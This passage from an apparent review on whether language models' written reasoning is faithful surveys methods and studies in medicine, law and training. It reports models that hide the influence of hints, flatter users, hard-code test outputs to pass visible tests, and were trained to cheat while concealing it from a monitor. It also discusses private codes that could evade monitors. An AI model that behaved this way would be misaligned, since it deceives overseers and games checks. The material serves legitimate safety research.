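| *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* | Measured | Edits to questions reviewed | Not tested | Partly tested |

No study in the table measures both whether a rationale is faithful and whether it helps people catch errors, so it is unknown whether more faithful rationales would help doctors make better decisions.

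### Law, driving and tree search

Lawyers already have a standard form for a chain of reasoning, the syllogism. Its major premise states the law, its minor premise states the facts, and its conclusion applies the law to the facts. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) had a language model reason in this form before it predicted a court's judgment. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) also argues for this form, on the grounds that specialised legal models do not clearly explain how they connect statutes with the facts. Barez and colleagues note that researchers call such outputs more explainable because they are structured and refer to legal sources, which are both properties of the text.

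Suppose a model writes that a statute punishes theft of goods worth over €1,000 with one to three years in prison, that the defendant took a bicycle worth €1,400, and that the sentence should be 20 months. A lawyer can look up the statute, compare the facts with the case file and confirm that 20 months is within the range. But the syllogism doesn't show why the model chose 20 months. If the model recommends 14 months for a defendant with a different name but the same facts, both rationales are legally sound, and the bias is visible only when someone compares the two cases. Researchers seem not to have published a faithfulness test of this kind for legal rationales, so claims that these rationales are interpretable rest on format and accuracy.

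Some autonomous driving systems write a chain of thought to justify their planned path. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a stationary sign, while the car's chain of thought includes the claim that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this claim will look for a fault in detection rather than in classification. Barez and colleagues cite real driving systems for what the developers claim, not as evidence that the rationales are faithful. An experimenter could test a real system's rationale by removing a cyclist from a recorded scene and checking whether the path and the rationale change together.

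Sound applied studies of tree-of-thought prompting are harder to find. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, covers both ToT and CoT but notes a surprising lack of research on how such models reason. Quick checks of partial solutions helped ToT in the Game of 24, but a partial diagnosis can rarely be checked that way, so the search would depend heavily on the model's own scores.

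### Checking a rationale on its merits

A defender of these systems can reply that a rationale need not be faithful to be useful. A doctor can check the stated findings against the patient's record and the stated rules against a guideline, and a lawyer can do the same with a case file and a statute. If the findings and rules are correct and the conclusion follows from them, the decision is justified, however the model reached it. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They describe a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data but explains it with textbook knowledge, and say the explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

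The reply works well when a reader can check every premise and the premises leave only one possible answer. Many clinical calculations, such as those in MedCalc-Bench, meet both conditions, since anyone with the patient's note and the formula can repeat them. Developers can also design models whose output is easier to check. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes DxDirector-7B, a diagnostic model that lists its steps separately, marks which content came from a physician and attaches medical literature to each of its own steps. The researchers inserted errors into random steps to test whether this format helps assign responsibility for a misdiagnosis. Physicians received too much of the blame with other models' output, and the assignment was more balanced with DxDirector's. But the researchers had written these errors into the text, and the same procedure can't locate an influence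 that the model never wrote down.

Many diagnoses don't meet the second condition, because the available evidence fits more than one disease. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 88.9% of open-ended questions correctly, and the researchers classified most of its wrong answers as clinically reasonable. A physician who checks only whether an answer is reasonable will accept these errors. This problem may grow as models improve, if obvious mistakes disappear sooner than plausible ones.

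A rationale can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. It might list four findings that support pneumonia and leave out a fifth that suggests a blood clot in the lung. To notice the omission, the doctor has to review the whole case again, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. People may not check that carefully. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study corrected wrong advice no more often when they could read the reasoning behind it.

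Even a perfect check of one decision gives little evidence about the next. Suppose a model detects lung cancer partly by recognising the type of scanner that a specialist hospital uses, but explains each diagnosis by the shape and size of the tumour. Radiologists will confirm these explanations as long as the diagnoses are right. If the hospital then buys a new scanner, the model may start to miss tumours, and its earlier rationales would have given no warning of this.

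## Can the written reasoning be made more faithful?

Developers can try to make a trace more faithful by restricting what each step can draw on, or by training the model to write traces that score better on faithfulness tests. A restriction provides a guarantee, but only for the part of the process it covers. Training can change the whole trace, but because it comes with no guarantee, the case for it depends on the quality of the tests.

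### Splitting the question into separate calls

A hint in the prompt can influence every word of an ordinary chain of thought. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reduced this influence in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* by having a model divide each question into simpler ones. For example, the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore becomes two subquestions about when each band formed. The answers, 1996 and 2004, show that The Shins came first. In factored decomposition, a program sends the model each subquestion in a separate call without the original question, and the model combines the answers in a final call. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in a single reply.

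Answering each subquestion in a separate call supports the same kind of causal claim as the log of a tree search. If the user adds "I think the answer is no", the remark can't affect the date the model gives for Paramore unless the subquestion includes it. The remark can still affect which subquestions the model generates and how the last call combines the answers.

The researchers compared the methods on 1,200 questions from four tasks, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

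| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Area over the early-answering curve | 10.8% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but it kept only a third of the accuracy that chain of thought adds to the 79.7% the model scored with examples and no reasoning. Decomposition within a single reply had mixed results. Inserted mistakes changed the answer three times as often as with ordinary chain of thought, but cutting the reasoning short changed it only slightly more often, and the model gave in to the user's suggestion more often. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rank this method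 above ordinary chain of thought because they average the scores.

The last row measures how much a suggestion harmed the answers, not whether the reasoning disclosed it. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion with any method. Factored decomposition therefore helped by keeping the influence out, which is a good remedy for influences that nobody wants. It also created new gaps in the reasoning. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and sometimes the subanswers supported several options and the last call chose between them without giving a reason.

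### Letting a program calculate the answer

Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT in 2023. The model translates the question into a symbolic form such as Python code, and a deterministic solver, rather than the model, computes the answer (survey: *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, 2025).

Take the earlier problem in which Courtney reports 48 people and Kelly says this is 20% too high. A model might write:

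```
reported = 48
excess = 0.20
actual = reported / (1 + excess)
print(actual)
```

The interpreter prints 40, and only these four lines determine that result. If an experimenter changes the excess to 0.50, the result becomes 32, as a reader would predict. An ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee this, because the model's answer may not follow from its written arithmetic.

Suppose the model instead wrote `actual = reported * (1 - excess)`, which gives 38.4. The formula is wrong, but the code explains 38.4 just as accurately as the first version explains 40. Neither version shows why the model chose to divide or multiply. If the user had suggested 38.4, the model could have chosen the formula to match, and the code would look the same. The model could also work out the answer internally and write `actual = 40`, in which case the solver only prints it.

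*Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same idea to logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". A correct answer does require a correct formulation, but a faithful account of the solver's work doesn't, since the solver follows a wrong formulation just as strictly.

In practice, however, the model can formulate a problem wrongly. In an example from *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, the rule is that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, so a reader can infer that Harry gains knowledge by reading *Walden*. The solver returns "uncertain" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the LINC system has the model translate a problem several times and takes the most frequent result. This can remove occasional mistakes, but it doesn't explain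 how the model arrives at each translation.

A solver also needs a problem that can be written in a formal language. Much of a medical or legal decision lies in judging which facts matter, and the model would make that judgement while translating the problem, before the solver runs.

### Training traces that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned a test of explanations into a training goal. They reward a trace if it helps a second model predict what the first would answer to a changed prompt. The main version works as follows:

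1. The researchers add a cue to a question with two options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state how the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
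5. Training makes successful traces more probable and failed ones less probable. The researchers repeat the process for up to six rounds.

Let x be the cued question, r the trace, y the answer, x′ the question without the cue and y′ the model's answer to it. With g for the simulator's prediction, the score of a trace is

$$F = \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x, r, y, x') = y'\,].$$

If the model answers D with the cue and B without it, a trace that discusses only biology will probably lead the simulator to predict D, which scores 0. A trace in which the model admits to following the professor scores 1. But if the model would have answered D anyway, the same admission misleads the simulator and scores 0, so the model can't succeed by always admitting influence.

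Hase and Potts measured success by the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects (TPR) and the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves alone:

$$G = \sqrt{\mathrm{TPR} \times (1 - \mathrm{FPR})},$$

where FPR is the rate of false alarms. For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 points, depending on the dataset. On SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87% with less than 3% false alarms. (By the formula, these rates imply a gain of at least 57 points, so the published figures don't quite agree.) A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, which is good evidence that the gain came from the traces.

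Training also worked much better than instructions. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B for exhaustive reasoning, gave it a definition of faithfulness, and described the test. The trained model scored 25 points higher than the untrained model did with the best of these prompts. Accuracy usually stayed within one or two points of its original level.

Some of the gains carried over to new datasets and new kinds of cue. After GPT-OSS-20B trained on cued MMLU questions, its score rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70% on kinds of cue it had not seen in training. But the training barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, although the training included them.

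In a second version, a language model wrote broader changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy improved by at most about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative traces. Training with cues also did not generalize to these broader changes.

In one example of what the model learned, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that the matter was minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its response to match her perspective.

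A reader can now detect the flattery, which is an improvement. It is less certain that the new trace describes the model's computation, because the training data contained many rewritten traces with such admissions. The model has evidently learned when an admission is accurate, but it may not deliberate in the way the trace describes.

### Changing how the model learns

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, changed how the model learns from rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Ideally, the prompt would affect the answer only through the chain, along the path P → C → A. If the model uses a hint without mentioning it, the hint affects the answer directly, along the path P → A.

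They set three requirements for a faithful chain. The chain is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. Sufficiency alone is easy, since any chain that ends by stating the answer is sufficient.

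To measure sufficiency, the researchers had a separate model read the chain and calculated how uncertain it was about the answer. For necessity, they calculated how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in the numerical representation of each token, and added up these responses for each part of the text. With R for the total of each part,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{R_{\text{chain}}}{R_{\text{prompt}} + R_{\text{chain}} + R_{\text{answer}}}.$$

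If the responses add up to 20 for the prompt, 70 for the chain and 10 for the answer, the chain's share is 70% and the prompt's share, which measures reliance on the shortcut, is 20%. Because the responses are summed over tokens, a long chain can have a large share even if no single token in it matters much.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures of sufficiency, necessity and shortcut reliance by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. A different measure of necessity, which hides the chain from the model and records how its answer probabilities shift, ranked DeepSeek higher. Because the check used only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

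The most successful training method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to parameter updates. The model still writes its answers as usual and receives the same rewards.

One experiment trained a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. With CoT Gradient, it mentioned the guess more often and answered more questions correctly when the guess was wrong. "Mentioning" means only that the chain contains the guessed number, so any chain that follows the guess and states its answer counts.

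A second experiment rewarded Gemma models for repairing code so that it passed visible tests. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all of them by storing the expected outputs in a table, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The chain almost never contained the table after ordinary training, but usually did with CoT Gradient. A monitor could then notice the cheating, although the model still cheated.

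The strongest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on mathematics without hints, using either ordinary training or CoT Gradient. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after either kind of training. Explicit acknowledgements of the hints became less frequent over the course of ordinary training but stayed stable with CoT Gradient, and accuracy without hints was the same for both. CoT Gradient therefore preserved disclosure of an influence that was absent from training. Two of the researchers' other methods, which block connections between the prompt and the answer, were too computationally demanding for this experiment because the resources they need grow with the square of the text's length.

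### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aim for monitorability, which requires only that an observer can predict the model's behaviour from its trace. For each question x, the model writes n traces z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right],$$

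where oᵢ is the output and |oᵢ| its length. A trace earns a high reward if its output is more probable after that trace than after the others. Suppose the one-token output "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, however well each trace explains the answer.

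This quantity estimates mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved earlier in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a trace must carry some information about the output to help a monitor, but such information may not be enough. For example, a trace might reveal how a program names its variables but not whether the program cheats. A trace could also earn the reward by copying the output, although the researchers did not observe this.

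The new method focuses on the least informative three quarters of the traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, so that it can't easily give familiar words a private meaning. To test the method, the researchers first trained a 7B Qwen model to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor, then tried to reverse that behaviour.

| Model | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating detected | False alarms |
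|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, far more solutions were correct and false alarms stayed rare. Most of the change was in the model's behaviour, because it now wrote traces that led to honest code. When it did cheat, the monitor still missed it more than 60% of the time.

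Another experiment started with a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to write shorter traces, which had lowered their legibility and coverage. The method recovered 56.3% of the drop on graduate-level science questions, the field it had trained on, 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, and 23.6% on AIME. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. However, the original drop on the science questions was only 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and legibility and coverage scores do not measure faithfulness.

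The researchers also counted traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B without the earlier shortening, the share on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%. That is about seven more traces out of 198, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. This result weakly supports the abstract's claim that the method makes consequential reasoning more common.

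### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency, which samples several chains and returns the most frequent answer, needs no training. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether it improves faithfulness as well as accuracy by giving 100 GSM8K problems to four models and sampling 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem. Mehta counted a chain as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when asked for only a number.

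| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's improvement with five chains. Mehta attributes Claude's results to overthinking and suggests that the model doubts correct first impressions when it has to produce several lines of reasoning.

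The procedure makes this explanation implausible. Each chain comes from a separate request with the same prompt, so the model can't take the other chains into account. Apart from chance, the average score per chain should be the same for 1, 5 and 20 chains, and Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large for chance. An error in collecting or reading the answers seems more likely. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, and 78% looks low for such a capable model when DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 98% of the same problems with a single chain.

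Such errors can greatly change a faithfulness score. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a program that read Claude's answers on a news-classification task mistook incidental words for the answer. After the researchers corrected the program, measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and the score for how necessary the steps were fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Mehta's metric also counts a chain as faithful if the model gives the right number at once and then reasons its way to a wrong one. And because he averaged over all chains, his results can't show whether the chains that reach the winning answer are more faithful than the rest, which is how voting could plausibly help.

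Voting makes the last stage of the decision transparent. If four of five chains end in 72, the program returns 72 because of that majority. But those four may reach 72 by different arguments, so none of them alone explains the result, and a shared hint could have influenced them all.

Agreement isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many chains will almost always return the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Neither the level of agreement nor the models' uncertainty about individual tokens reliably identified these problems in advance.

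### When only the score improves

*Position* (2026) proposes using tests of faithfulness as training objectives. The main difficulty is that a model may learn to pass the test without becoming more faithful. For example, a test that cuts or corrupts a trace rewards a model whose answers depend on the trace, so a model could do well by becoming more error-prone whenever the trace looks unusual.

*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a reward of this kind. The reward did not improve faithfulness on any of the separate checks, compared with a reward for accuracy alone or with no further training. One suggested explanation is that the model could raise the reward by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contained. But the quantity the reward targeted did not rise either, so the training may have failed. Scores also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between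 different rewards, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a reward works.

To guard against dependence on format alone, an experimenter can use a content control, replacing the trace with filler of the same kind and length and counting only the additional effect of the real text. Hase and Potts guard against empty confessions by penalising false ones, and they compare their simulator with one that never sees the trace. They also test on new cues and datasets. The method did poorly on cues that argue against an option, so testing only the familiar type of cue would have made it look far more general.

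Anwar and colleagues do not reward any particular monitor's verdict, so the model has no specific monitor to deceive. Their penalty discourages a private code but can't rule one out. Jia and colleagues have the best protection against such deception in their mathematics experiment, where the training contained no hints and did not reward mentioning them. The model's later acknowledgements of hints therefore can't have been a trick for earning reward. Even so, an acknowledgement shows only that the model disclosed one known influence, and other influences may have remained hidden.

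### Checking the trace against activations

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to be a correct causal account of the model's computation, so a direct check has to compare the text with the model's activations. The simplest tool is a probe, which predicts a property from the activations. Anwar and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a distilled DeepSeek model would go on to give an unsafe response. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe responses and on unsafe ones) was 71.4% before they trained the model and 80.2% after. The better of two text-only monitors improved from 63.8% to 74.6%.

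A probe is cheap to run once trained, but it needs labelled examples of whatever it has to detect.

Unlike a probe, activation patching can test whether the model uses the information in its activations. Suppose a prompt contains the remark that a professor favours D, and the model answers D after writing a trace that discusses only biology. The experimenter runs the model again with a neutral remark of the same length, saves the activations at those words, and inserts them into the original run while keeping the trace fixed. If the answer changes to B, the professor's remark had a direct effect that the trace omitted. If the answer stays at D, the remark may still have affected it indirectly, by changing which arguments the model wrote in the trace. To test for this, the experimenter has to repeat the procedure while the model is writing those arguments.

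The number of runs needed rises quickly with the length of the trace. For a model with 40 layers and a trace of 300 sentences, testing every sentence at every layer takes 12,000 runs for one answer. Experimenters can reduce this number by testing groups of layers or sentences, but they may then miss influences that cancel out within a group. They can also miss an effect if the model reaches the same answer by a second route, as can happen when they edit the text. They also have to work out what the relevant activations represent before comparing them with a sentence about biology.

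All of this requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give to ordinary users. A hospital or court that uses one of these models can inspect at most the text, so it has to rely on the developer for such checks.
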